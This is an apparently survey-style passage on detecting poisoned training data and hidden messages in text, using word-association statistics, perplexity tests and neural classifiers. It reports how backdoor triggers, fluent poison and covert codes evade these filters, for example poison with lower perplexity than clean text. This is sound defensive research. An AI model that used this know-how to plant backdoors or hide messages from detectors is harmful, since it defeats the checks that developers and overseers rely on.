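A synonym can have a perfectly normal frequency and still be wrong for its sentence. English speakers drink strong tea, and "powerful tea" is odd although both words are common. The usual measure of such preferences is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

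PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b))]

PMI is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, positive if they occur together more often and negative if they do so less often. A text with many substituted synonyms has more weakly associated neighbouring words than normal text. N-gram tests also rely on which words usually occur together, but they score sequences of n consecutive words instead of pairs. The first published test against synonym substitution was an n-gram test. According to Nechta and Fionov, it missed 15.1% of altered sentences, but it was too unreliable on normal sentences for practical use.

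Steganographers could run the same check before sending a message. One scheme that Xiang and colleagues describe checks each candidate synonym against Google's n-gram counts and uses only those that fit the context. Detection then required a finer measure of fit than these counts. Xiang and colleagues represented every word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Their score for a synonym adds up its similarity to the ten or so words around it, giving more weight to informative words than to "the" or "of".

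They illustrate it with the line "He holds him with his glittering eye". Google returned more results for "glittery" than for "glittering", so a test based on overall frequency would pick "glittery" as the original word. In context, "glittering" scored highest of the four candidates. If many words in a text score below an available synonym, someone has probably substituted them for the original words.

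Xiang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 Project Gutenberg texts and six sets of stegotext made from them. Their detector's F1 exceeded 90% on every set, including those made by matrix coding and by the damage-minimising scheme. On average it beat two detectors based on synonym frequency by 11.01% and 4.8%, both of which did poorly when T-Lex used only a quarter of the available capacity. The test sets were balanced and the texts were long, so the detector would do much worse on fine-tuning data where examples are short and poison is rare.

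Research on hiding and detecting messages in text has since shifted to generated stegotext. In their survey, Yan and colleagues still consider modified text vulnerable to statistical detection, but all the detectors they classify are neural networks.

### From word counts to word–label links

A defender can test whether a word occurs too often in the training data, as a steganalyst would, or whether it occurs too often with one particular label, the category that a model should learn to assign to the example. The second test has no counterpart in steganalysis, but it comes closer to measuring what makes poison work.

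He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, turned the second question into a filter. For a word that occurs in n examples, let p̂ be the share of those examples that have a given label, and p the share of all examples that have it. The score is

z = (p̂ − p) / √[p · (1 − p) / n]

The denominator is the standard deviation that p̂ would have if the word were unrelated to the label. A z of 2 means p̂ is two standard deviations higher than expected.

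Suppose half of all examples have the target label, and a word occurs in 40 examples, 38 of which have that label. Then p̂ is 0.95, the denominator is √(0.25/40), or 0.079, and z is 0.45/0.079, or about 5.7. A count of 40 might not look unusual, especially if the reference text is on a slightly different subject, but the word's link with the label is very strong.

Now suppose the trigger is a common word with 4,000 uses, and 40 of these are in poisoned examples, all with the target label. The other 3,960 uses divide evenly between the two labels, so 2,020 of the 4,000 have the target label. The share is 0.505, the denominator is 0.0079, and z is about 0.6, which is too small to flag the word. Testing the word's count doesn't flag it either, because adding 40 uses to a dataset that would otherwise have had 3,960 is again an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations.

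When half the examples have the target label, z is roughly the number of poisoned uses divided by the square root of all uses. To give this common word a z of 5, an attacker would have to poison about 316 of its uses. The same number of poisoned uses produces a lower z when the word is more common, so a trigger that is a familiar topic or name is hard for the test to detect.

### Thousands of words at once

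A dataset may contain 20,000 different words, and the filter computes a z-score for each. In a clean dataset, about 0.27% of them, or 54 words, will look suspicious by chance, with a z-score above 3 or below −3. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 20,000 words at 5%, the risk for each word must be only 0.00025%, which raises the cut-off to about 4.7. The word with a z-score of 5.7 is still above it.

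This calculation assumes that z follows a bell curve, which fails for rare words and rare labels. Suppose that 1% of examples have a certain label and that a word occurs in just two examples, both with that label. Its z is about 14, which would be almost impossible under a bell curve, but the actual probability is 1 in 10,000. Among 20,000 words that each occur in two examples, a defender should expect two to match the label this way by chance. Using an exact binomial calculation or ignoring words below some minimum count avoids the mistake.

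Neither correction removes links that are real and harmless. In film reviews, for example, "dull" naturally occurs mostly with the negative label. If it occurs in 500 reviews and 95% of them are negative, z is about 20, far higher than for the poisoned word in the example. He et al. therefore compare words with one another, treating a word as suspicious if its z is about 18 standard deviations or more from the mean over all words. The filter then deletes the examples in which a suspicious word occurs with the label it is linked to.

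So high a cut-off suits heavy poisoning. With a 50% base rate, z can never exceed the square root of the number of examples that contain the word, so even a perfect link needs 324 examples to reach 18. The scores of unrelated words have a standard deviation of about 1, and real links widen the spread, so a cut-off of 18 standard deviations is at least about that demanding. Fifty poisoned examples with a trigger that occurs nowhere else would reach a z of only 7.1. A defender who expects so few would need a lower cut-off and would then have to read through many harmless words. (With a rarer target label the ceiling is higher.)

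### The z-score filter on poisoned labels

He et al. tested the filter on four public datasets: sentences from film reviews, tweets labelled as offensive or not, news articles sorted by subject, and pairs of questions and sentences. They poisoned 20% of each training set with rare tokens, a fixed sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The table gives the single-word filter's hit rate, followed by its false-alarm rate.

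| Dataset | Rare tokens | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 24.6% | 98.8% / 26.5% |
| Tweets | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 3.9% | 98.8% / 1.1% |
| News | 100% / 3.6% | 100% / 5.5% | 74.1% / 12.1% |
| Question pairs | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.3% | 99.5% / 2.9% |

In the last column, the trigger was a sentence structure rather than a particular word. That structure tends to bring certain joining words with it, and these became linked to the target label. The false alarms for the fixed sentence probably arose in a similar way, because its words were ordinary and the filter also removed clean reviews that contained them.

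The filter also worked against common triggers. When He and colleagues replaced the rare tokens with words of medium or high frequency, filtering still reduced the attack's success rate to between 5% and 9%, about the same as for a model trained on clean data. This is consistent with the example of 40 poisoned uses among 4,000, because 20% poison in the film reviews means over 13,000 examples, enough to stand out against almost any number of ordinary uses.

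Filtering on pairs of adjacent words worked less well than filtering on single words. It stopped the fixed-sentence attack, but the rare-token attack still succeeded 100% of the time and the sentence-structure attack about 94% of the time. A token that appears in different places has different neighbours, so its occurrences are split among many pairs, each too rare to score highly.

He and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison with the sentence-structure trigger. At 5%, the single-word filter caught 99.3% of the poison in both datasets they tried, with 0.1% false alarms. At 1%, it caught 99.6% in the question pairs and 82.9% in the film reviews, but the false-alarm rates rose to 20.6% and 18.7%, respectively. Only about 4% of the flagged film reviews were poisoned. Filtering still halved the attack's success rate on the film reviews, from about 76% to 38%, compared with 17% for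 a model trained on clean data. At 1%, two detectors based on a model's internal representations missed 72% and 99% of the poison in the question pairs.

A high hit rate did not always protect the model. For the news articles, He and colleagues combined the word filter with one based on grammatical structure, which raised the hit rate for the sentence-structure trigger to 92.8%. About 1,550 poisoned examples remained, about 2% of the filtered set, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. The remaining examples can also affect one model more than another. With the same combined filter on the question pairs, the attack succeeded 19% of the time against BERT, a small language model from 2018, but 60% of the time against the base version of RoBERTa, a closely related model with better training.

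Another drawback of the combined filter is that it deleted between 19% and 44% of the examples, when only 20% were poisoned. The models' ordinary accuracy barely fell, perhaps because these datasets are large and repetitive. Deleting as much of a small, carefully written fine-tuning set might reduce accuracy more.

These experiments give direct evidence about word–label tests on poisoned data, but only for classification with a handful of labels, and much of today's fine-tuning data has no labels. Most of the experiments also used heavy poisoning. He and colleagues chose the cut-off after preliminary experiments and checked it on two of the same datasets, so their figures may be somewhat too favorable. They did not test triggers based on writing style.

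### A word-frequency filter against fluent poison

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing a steganalysis count on modern fine-tuning data. The data consisted of prompts and short responses. The poisoned examples were fluent and contained no overt references to their subject, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They were meant to make the trained model favour that subject.

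For each word w, their filter computes

ratio(w) = f(w, dataset) / [f(w, reference) + 1/N]

where f is the word's share of all words and N is the size of the reference. The small term 1/N prevents division by zero when a word is missing from the reference. The filter deletes every example that contains at least one word with a ratio above a threshold. The reference was Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 prompts and responses. To set the threshold, Draganov and colleagues ran the filter on Dolly, another public set, and chose the lowest value that flagged no more than 5% of it.

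In an initial check, the filter caught every example poisoned with an inserted rare token and raised no false alarms. It flagged between 4.1% and 5.1% of the fluent poisoned examples, depending on the subject, compared with 3.6% of a clean dataset. The flagged examples often contained nothing more suspicious than code formatting. In a set of 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned, even at the highest of these detection rates, the filter would flag some 360 examples and only about three would be poisoned, hardly better than a random selection.

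To check whether a poor reference text had caused the failure, Draganov and colleagues also tried the filter with a clean version of the same dataset as the reference, so that the poison was the only systematic difference. The hit rate rose only to between 4.3% and 5.4%, so a better reference wouldn't have fixed the test. The filter needs at least one word whose frequency rises sharply, and this poison apparently had few.

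The tuned filter also gave opposite results on two control datasets from earlier research. It caught all the poison in a dataset that gave the model the persona of Hitler and none in a dataset about Israeli dishes, with no false alarms on either. This may be because the poison in the first dataset used distinctive words, while the words used in the second dataset's poison were also common in clean examples. If so, validating the filter on only the first dataset would have badly misled a defender.

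Draganov and colleagues compared the filter with a language-model judge, GPT-5.1-mini. In the basic version, the judge read up to 1,000 examples, listed any suspicious themes and checked every example against them. It flagged at most 1.2% of the fluent poison, compared with 7.8% of the clean dataset. In the informed version, the judge received a full description of the attack, including the target. It caught all the poison in both control datasets but only 1.4% to 5.8% of the fluent poison.

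In separate trials closer to steganography, Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two covert codes from work by Davies and colleagues, in which the choice of an innocent-looking response carries the meaning. A judge with the codebook, this time GPT-5, removed all 1,035 coded examples in each trial and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Few defenders will ever have the codebook.

They then trained four models on each filtered dataset and asked them to name their favourite religion, president and so on. The table shows how often the models named the target, averaged over the four models and four subjects. Models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time.

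| Treatment of the data | Poison removed | Target named after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | about 10% | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, public reference | 4.1–5.1% | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, clean version as reference | 4.3–5.4% | 52.8% |
| Judge without a description | 0.1–1.2% | 53.3% |
| Judge with a full description | 1.4–5.8% | 47.7% |

The differences between the rows are small compared with the variation between models and subjects. Paraphrasing every response, as an active warden would, lowered the figure further, to 35.9%. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, though, so deleting examples could shrink a dataset but not lower the proportion that was poisoned. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well the same filters would work when only a minority of examples are poisoned. The hit rates are more useful, and they are very low.

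Filters based on embeddings, which represent each example as a vector and look for unusual groups or outliers, did no better. For these filters, Draganov and colleagues report only the results after training, and only for GPT-4.1 Mini. With four such filters, the model named the target 30% to 82% of the time, about as often as after random deletion (36% to 78%).

They also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the same poison, which no real defender would have. It sorted examples into five classes, one for clean examples and one for each of the four subjects. Its accuracy was 40% according to the appendix and roughly 30% according to the main text, compared with 20% for guessing. After the classifier was used to filter the data, the model never named Stalin, whose examples the classifier had recognised best, but the attack still worked for the other three subjects at rates between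 34% and 56%.

### Responses without labels

None of these eleven defences tested whether particular words in the prompts are associated with particular responses. The z-score can test this without labels if the defender replaces them with a yes-or-no property of the response, such as whether it refuses the request, contains a web link, recommends a product or criticises somebody. A hostile tone would be a suitable property for the backdoor from Hughes and colleagues in which responses disparage a famous person. If 10% of all responses are hostile, but 45 of the 50 responses to prompts containing the person's name are hostile, z is about 19. No published trial supports this use, which extrapolates from the results on labelled data.

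The difficulty is knowing which properties to test. With 20,000 words and 200 properties, there are 4 million combinations, and the Bonferroni cut-off rises from 4.7 to about 5.7. The word with 38 target labels out of 40 would then be borderline. A defender who tries properties until one looks suspicious needs to correct for all the properties tried, even if the report includes only the last one.

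If the defender tests words in the prompt against words in the response, they don't have to choose which properties to test. PMI is a natural score for these pairs. Suppose that in 10,000 examples one word occurs in 50 prompts and another in 100 responses. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in half an example on average. If they occur together in 25, their PMI is log₂(50), or 5.6 bits. But two words that occur only once each, in the same example, have a PMI of 13.3 bits, so the defender must exclude rare pairs or the top of the list will be full of coincidences. Pairs with a legitimate connection, such as "France" and "Paris", will rank below these. An earlier, trusted version of the dataset would help, because the defender could look only for links that have since become much stronger.

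Variation in wording weakens both methods. Hughes and colleagues, for example, referred to the politician by various titles. If each of four titles occurs in ten examples, all with the suspicious property, and the base rate is 50%, each title has a z of 3.2 and none passes the cut-off. Counted as one feature, they have a z of 6.3. Grouping names for the same person or thing before testing therefore helps, but it will not help with a style or a slight lean that has no fixed vocabulary.

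An association test also needs contrast within the data. If a whole dataset has the same bias, as in the main experiments of Draganov and colleagues, prompts with a given word get much the same treatment as prompts without it. The defender would have to compare the dataset with a clean one instead. The tuned word-frequency filter made this comparison for single words and still missed about 95% of the poison.

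## Testing how predictable the text is

Word counts ignore word order and most context. A language model uses both, because the probability it gives each word depends on all the words before it. A defender can use these probabilities to check whether the words of an example were likely in context. The usual summary is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the whole text.

### What perplexity measures

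For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Many papers use logarithms to base 2 and raise 2 to the result, which gives the same perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts the text as poorly, on average, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

Suppose a sentence has ten tokens with an average log-probability of −3. Its perplexity is e³, or about 20. If somebody inserts a token with a log-probability of −12, a chance of about six in a million, the total becomes −42 over eleven tokens. The average falls to −3.8, and the perplexity rises to about 45. In practice it would usually rise further, because a stray word also makes the next words harder to predict. If somebody instead rewrites the sentence so that every token's log-probability drops by 0.1, the perplexity rises only to about 22, which is far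 less than the ordinary variation between sentences.

### How hidden bits raise perplexity

Steganalysts adopted this measure early. Meng, Huang and colleagues based a detector on it in *Linguistic steganography detection based on perplexity*, and Meng, Hang and colleagues tested a similar one on the output of Nicetext and Texto in *Linguistic steganography detection algorithm using statistical language model*. The output of those programs is easy to detect because neighbouring words in it are only weakly related.

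In generated stegotext, perplexity depends on the embedding rate. A sender who wants to hide more bits in each word needs more candidates to choose from, and the additional candidates are the less likely ones. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with their Huffman-coding system from 2018, using 1,000 generated sentences at each rate. These are their results for film reviews:

| Bits per word | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation |
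|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| 2.00 | 20.4 | 6.0 |
| 2.94 | 35.0 | 17.6 |
| 3.64 | 73.5 | 36.7 |
| 3.99 | 137.1 | 64.7 |

News articles and tweets gave much the same pattern. An older system with fixed-length codes stayed at about 430 whatever the rate.

Yang and colleagues assumed, understandably but wrongly, that stegotext with a lower perplexity was statistically closer to the human text on which they had trained their model.

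### Text that is too predictable

People often don't choose the most likely word, so a text made only of likely words is abnormal too. If every word of a letter comes from a table like the earlier one for the word after "I", with eight candidates whose probabilities run from 1/4 down to 1/16, ordinary sampling gives an average surprise (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) of 2.75 bits per word and a perplexity of 6.7. A sender who hides one bit per word by using only the two most likely candidates lowers the perplexity to 4. A sender who gives all eight candidates three-bit codes, and so uses them equally often, raises it to 9.5. Both letters are abnormal, but a warden who looks only for high perplexity would accept the letter with a perplexity of 4 as especially natural.

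Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *VAE-Stega*, named this problem the perceptual-statistical imperceptibility conflict, or Psic effect. Text that looks more fluent to a reader can be further from the statistics of real writing. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, measured both properties for several systems. They expressed the distance from real text as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one neural system trained on film reviews, they found:

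| Bits per word | Perplexity | Divergence from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1.98 | 10.2 | 0.303 |
| 2.68 | 12.8 | 0.268 |
| 3.35 | 17.0 | 0.227 |

As this system hid more bits, its output became less fluent and more like real reviews. These two changes tend to occur together, but not always. In Lin and colleagues' own system, which gives the language model samples of real text to imitate, perplexity rose from 8.8 to 45 while the divergence barely changed, from 0.179 to 0.186.

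In *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019), Dai and Cai showed that several steganographic systems were hard to detect only if unstated assumptions about the statistics of fluent text held. They proposed measuring the total variation distance between the language model and its altered version instead.

A perplexity test should therefore have two thresholds, to flag text that is either unusually predictable or unusually surprising. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve in clean text and the defender accepts 5% false alarms. If poisoned text follows the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations, a test with only an upper threshold catches 64% of it, while a two-sided test that splits its false alarms evenly catches 52%. If the curve is shifted down by the same amount, the two-sided test still catches 52%, but the one-sided test catches only about 0.01%.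 A defender who doesn't know whether the poison will raise or lower perplexity should use the two-sided test, even though it catches less of the poison that raises it.

Stegotext can also have nearly normal perplexity and still be detectable by other means. *Graph-Stega* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) hid bits in what a sentence is about rather than in how it is worded. Its stegotext had a perplexity of 173 to 186 across the three embedding rates, compared with 165 for normal sentences, but a trained classifier reached 72% accuracy at the highest rate. The classifier's precision and F1 imply that it caught about 97% of the stegotext but also flagged about 53% of the normal sentences, so it would be of little use where hidden messages are rare.

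### Scores for parts of a text

Averaging over a whole text hides which tokens are surprising. In a text of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, inserting one token at −12 raises the perplexity to 22, and lowering every token's log-probability by 0.1 has almost the same effect. Measuring each token's surprise separately distinguishes the two cases, because the inserted token's surprise is far higher than the rest.

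In *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021) averaged the perplexity at each token position over 1,000 stegotexts and 1,000 real film reviews, and found a clear difference between the two. A single threshold on the perplexity of the whole text would also have separated most of the stegotexts from the reviews. However, they scored the texts with the same model that had generated the stegotext, which a warden would rarely have. The difference remained when they rescored the texts with a model trained on 10,000 other reviews, but disappeared when they used a network with random weights. The scoring model apparently needs to have learned the kind of text being tested, but it doesn't have to be the sender's.

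The variance of the surprise is another useful score. It is low in a text of uniformly likely words, whereas human writing tends to mix predictable words with surprising ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2008) already measured both the level and the spread of a word statistic similar to entropy in *Effective linguistic steganography detection*.

Another refinement compares one part of a text with another. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies this to documents that a model looks up before it answers. The test splits each document in two, computes the perplexity of each half and flags the document if they differ too much. It also flags the document if the higher perplexity is above a set limit, because two equally odd halves would show no difference. In the example of ten tokens and one insertion, the half with the stray token would have a perplexity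 of 90 and the other half 20, which makes the insertion much easier to detect than a perplexity of 45 for the whole text. The test relies on poison being disfluent in places, so it may miss fluent poison.

Token ranks record only the order of the candidates at each position, not their probabilities, with the most likely token ranked 1. They are useful for detecting stegotext from systems like the one by Yang and colleagues from 2018, which chooses each word from a fixed number of the most likely candidates. If that number is eight, no word after the first can rank below eighth. Suppose that 15% of words in real text rank below eighth. A real sentence of 20 words would then contain no such words only about 4% of the time, and ten sentences in a row without any would be very strong evidence of a cut-off. But developers often use the same cut-off in ordinary text generation to avoid odd words,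 so a lack of low-ranking words in model-written data may only reflect the program's settings.

### ONION and inserted words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, brought perplexity to backdoor defence. Their method deletes each word of a text in turn and records how much the perplexity falls:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. In the example with one inserted token, deleting that token lowers the perplexity from about 45 to 20, so its score is about 25. Deleting any ordinary token raises the perplexity to 49, so its score is about −4. If every token has become slightly less likely, deleting one barely changes the average, so every score is about zero.

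ONION then removes the words whose score passes a threshold. Qi and colleagues scored texts with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and set the threshold as low as they could without harming accuracy on normal text. They designed the method to clean the inputs of a model already in use, and tested it mainly that way. On film reviews with inserted rare words, it removed 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed were not triggers.

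In an appendix they applied ONION to training data, which is direct evidence for screening. They cleaned the poisoned film reviews, trained BERT on the result and measured how often the attack still worked:

| Inserted trigger | Success without cleaning | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 13% |
| Words of medium frequency | 100% | 20% |
| Common words | 93% | 17% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 97% |

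Testing predictability has an advantage over counting because common words can stand out as much as rare ones if they are in the wrong place. The fixed sentence survived because ONION seldom removed all of its words, and the remaining ones could still act as the trigger. ONION worked less well on an older type of network, where the attack with common words still succeeded 46% of the time.

A defender could discard any example with a flagged word instead of deleting the word, which might well work better against inserted sentences. But a filter with the same threshold would also throw away about 29% of the clean data, since 29% of normal reviews lost at least one word when Qi and colleagues cleaned them.

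Later attacks largely evade ONION. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a retest on several models. On news articles, one attack succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time after ONION was applied, but two others still succeeded at least 98% of the time. On a set of short questions, three of the four attacks stayed at 98% or above.

Perplexity filters are also less common in practice than their long history suggests. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran published poisoned datasets and their clean counterparts through filters that developers use to curate pretraining text. Movie-style reviews with a rare-word trigger are the easiest case for a perplexity test, yet they passed the individual filters only 3.4 percentage points less often than clean reviews, and a perplexity filter accounted for the whole difference. The three published text pipelines in the comparison leave that filter out,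 and they passed poisoned and clean reviews at the same rate.

### Trials on fluent poison

In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), Xue, Zhang and Xie report that tests for anomalous tokens become much less effective when the poisoned text is fluent. Other trials suggest that fluent poisoned text may even have lower perplexity than clean text.

The clearest direct evidence comes from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a paper on poisoned benchmarks and training sets. It compares the GPT-2 perplexity of poisoned inputs with that of an equal number of clean ones, treating high perplexity as suspicious:

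| Inputs | Median, clean | Median, poisoned | Poisoned input scores higher | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 41% of pairs | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 10% of pairs | 0% |
| Harmless requests | 92.4 | 34.8 | 8% of pairs | 0% |

Flagging inputs at random would have caught 5% of the poisoned ones, so the filter did worse than chance on all three sets. The paper acknowledges that filtering for low perplexity instead might help. For the tweets and the requests, the poisoned input had lower perplexity in about nine out of ten pairs of one poisoned and one clean input. We can't tell from this how many poisoned inputs such a filter would catch at a 5% false alarm rate. The poisoned inputs in those two sets also shared a subject, which may account for their low perplexity as much as anything the attacker did.

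The same paper also measured how well a model predicted each response from its prompt after training on the poisoned data for two passes. Almost every poisoned response was then more predictable than almost every clean one, because the model had learned the planted rule. A defender who scores data with a model that has already trained on it should therefore examine the most predictable responses, though these will also include legitimate ones that follow a fixed pattern, such as standard refusals.

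*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports consistent evidence from a similar test on documents planted in collections that a model searches for answers, with Llama-2-7B as the scoring model. In a collection of financial texts, the planted documents had a mean perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the clean ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed all of them. In a collection of general-knowledge passages, the two means were almost equal (13.1 and 13.3), yet a planted document had higher perplexity than a clean one in 76% of pairs. The same method can thus produce planted texts that tend to have lower perplexity than clean ones in one collection and higher perplexity in another, and the difference between means can be a poor guide to which is the case.

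In a third collection, the perplexity of the planted texts also varied much less than that of the clean passages, with a standard deviation of 2.1 compared with 101.1. A large group of documents with a perplexity of 12 might be suspicious, even though a single one is not.

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, measured the perplexity of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The scores of 100 poisoned traces and 100 clean ones overlapped heavily. A threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. With samples this small, that difference could easily be chance, so the result gives no evidence that the test can tell poisoned traces from clean ones. In most of their experiments, they poisoned 1% of the training data. At that rate, the same threshold would remove one or two of the ten poisoned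 traces in a set of 1,000, and about 178 clean ones.

This is direct evidence, but the poisoned traces were all about organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. Chemical names and formulas could themselves raise or lower perplexity, which might have hidden a real effect of the poison. Clean chemistry traces would have been a better reference. The trial also treated only high perplexity as suspicious, so it doesn't show whether a two-sided test would have done better.

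### What else moves the score

**The scoring model.** A perplexity can only be interpreted relative to the model that produced it. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing values across models or datasets. The figures above illustrate the problem, since some stegotext scores 15 in one paper while normal sentences score 165 in another. The value also depends on whether perplexity is calculated per word or per token. If a sentence of 20 words has a total log-probability of −60, its perplexity per word is 20. If the model splits those words into 26 tokens, its perplexity per token is 10.

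The model should also be trained on the kind of text it scores. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applied ONION to program code and replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on source code. Researchers still use GPT-2 for these tests, although it is now very old. A current model would predict most clean text better, which should make a misplaced word stand out more. But it would also predict fluent poison better, so it wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between clean and poisoned text. If the dataset being screened is public, the model may have been trained on it, in which case the well-known examples will have misleadingly low scores.

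Perplexity varies more by chance in short texts than in long ones. Suppose the surprise of individual tokens, in natural-log units, has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and that tokens are independent. About two thirds of ten-token texts will then have a perplexity between 9 and 44, while about two thirds of 1,000-token texts will fall between 18.6 and 21.7. A fixed upper threshold of 40 would flag many clean one-line answers and almost no long ones. The opening words of any text are also harder to predict because they have little context before them, and this raises perplexity most in short texts.

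Longer texts are easier to screen if the altered wording runs throughout. The drop of 0.1 per token is too small to detect in ten tokens, but over 10,000 it amounts to four standard deviations. Meng, Hang and colleagues found in *Attacks on translation based steganography* that their detector became more accurate as the text grew, passing 92% beyond 60 sentences. If the poison is confined to one place, extra length dilutes its effect on the average score. The defender should therefore compare each example with reference texts of similar length, and look at the highest token scores as well as the average.

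**Topic and genre.** In the table of poisoned inputs, the median perplexity of clean text ranges from 25 for exam questions to 233 for tweets. If a dataset mixed the two, a filter for high perplexity would remove mostly tweets, and a filter for low perplexity would remove mostly exam questions. The poisoned tweets, with a median of 59, would fall in between and look normal. Mismatched reference text is a problem for any test, but perplexity is especially sensitive to it because genre affects nearly every word.

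Clean responses written by a language model tend to have low perplexity, particularly if the scoring model is similar to the one that wrote them. Human text is therefore a poor reference for a synthetic dataset, but with a model-written reference, any examples written by people become outliers. If people wrote 500 of a dataset's 10,000 examples, removing the 5% with the highest perplexity could remove most of the human writing and leave fluent, model-written poison in place.

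### Honest contributors above and below the thresholds

A strict upper threshold on perplexity more often flags writing that differs from what the scoring model has mostly seen, such as text from speakers of regional dialects, people who mix languages, specialists with an unusual vocabulary and anyone who writes in terse notes. The ONION results are weak evidence of this, since most of the harmless words it removed were rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 examples come from such writers and score one standard deviation higher than the rest. A threshold that flags 5% of everyone else's examples will flag about 26% of theirs, or 78 examples. If the dataset also holds 50 poisoned examples with normal perplexity, the same threshold will catch two or three of them.

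A lower threshold, which removes text that is too predictable, excludes different people. Legal clauses, safety instructions, recipes and familiar quotations are predictable because their wording is standard and often carefully chosen. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that a cut-off low enough to catch its planted documents would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. Either threshold could exclude people who write in a second language, since unidiomatic phrasing raises perplexity and a small vocabulary lowers it.

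Setting a separate threshold for each source would be fairer to these contributors, but if one source is mostly poison, the poison will pass a threshold fitted to that source. The defender can reduce this risk by fitting each threshold to an earlier, trusted sample from the same contributor. The defender can also send flagged examples to a reader who knows the dialect or subject instead of deleting them automatically.

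## Training a classifier to recognise altered text

A word count or a perplexity score measures a property that the analyst chose in advance. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (2024) describes how, since about 2018, researchers have increasingly left that choice to neural networks. The researchers label a collection of cover texts and stegotexts, then train a classifier on them to estimate the probability that a new text carries a hidden message. The classifier flags the text if that probability passes a threshold, often 50%. It can use differences that nobody thought to measure, but it needs labelled examples of what it should find. It will also use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to the hidden message.

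### From word windows to language models

FCN, one of the simplest of these detectors, turns each word into a vector and uses a single layer of artificial neurons to look for correlations between words. Convolutional detectors slide a window along the text to detect odd combinations of neighbouring words. *TS-CNN* (2018) describes an early example and a collection of 216,000 texts for training and testing it. TS-CSW, a later design, uses windows of several widths, so it can detect both odd word pairs and longer odd phrases.

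Recurrent detectors read the words in order and update a running summary after each one, which lets them relate words that are far apart. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TS-RNN*, reasoned that hiding bits distorts the probability of each word given its context, and that a recurrent network could learn the pattern of these distortions. One version of their detector reads the text both forwards and backwards and classifies it from the two final summaries. These are its accuracies on English text:

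| Bits per word | News | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 91.0% | 79.1% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 99.2% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

The reported precision and recall are consistent with test sets containing equal numbers of cover texts and stegotexts. At one bit per word, they imply a hit rate of about 86% and a false-alarm rate of about 4% for film reviews, but 77% and 18% for tweets. The network could also estimate how many bits per word were hidden in a text. Choosing among six rates, from zero to five bits per word, it was right for about 91% of news texts, 93% of film reviews and 80% of tweets.

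The stegotext in this trial came from a system published in 2017, whose coding method leaves large statistical differences. Newer methods are harder to detect. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared several generations of detectors on stegotext that GPT-2 had written with three embedding methods: Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping. Arithmetic coding divides the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to the words' probabilities and uses the message to select a point in it, so the selected words follow the model's probabilities closely. Adaptive dynamic grouping sorts words into groups of nearly equal total probability and uses the message to select a group. For each combination of method and text source, the study used 10,000 human-written sentences and 10,000 stegotexts, a fifth of them for testing. The table shows accuracy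 on film reviews.

| Detector | Arithmetic | Huffman | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-CSW | 68.2% | 79.1% | 71.8% |
| TS-RNN | 72.2% | 81.2% | 72.0% |
| FCN | 73.4% | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| BERT with a recurrent network | 74.4% | 82.0% | 66.9% |
| Llama-7B before fine-tuning | 52.5% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama-7B after fine-tuning | 89.4% | 91.0% | 89.2% |

BERT-based detectors start with a model pretrained on a large body of text to represent each word using the words on both sides of it. A small classifier on top then learns to separate altered from unaltered text. Some designs add other information, such as the grammatical links between words that SeSy uses. In this comparison, BERT brought little improvement, and on grouping it did worse than the older networks.

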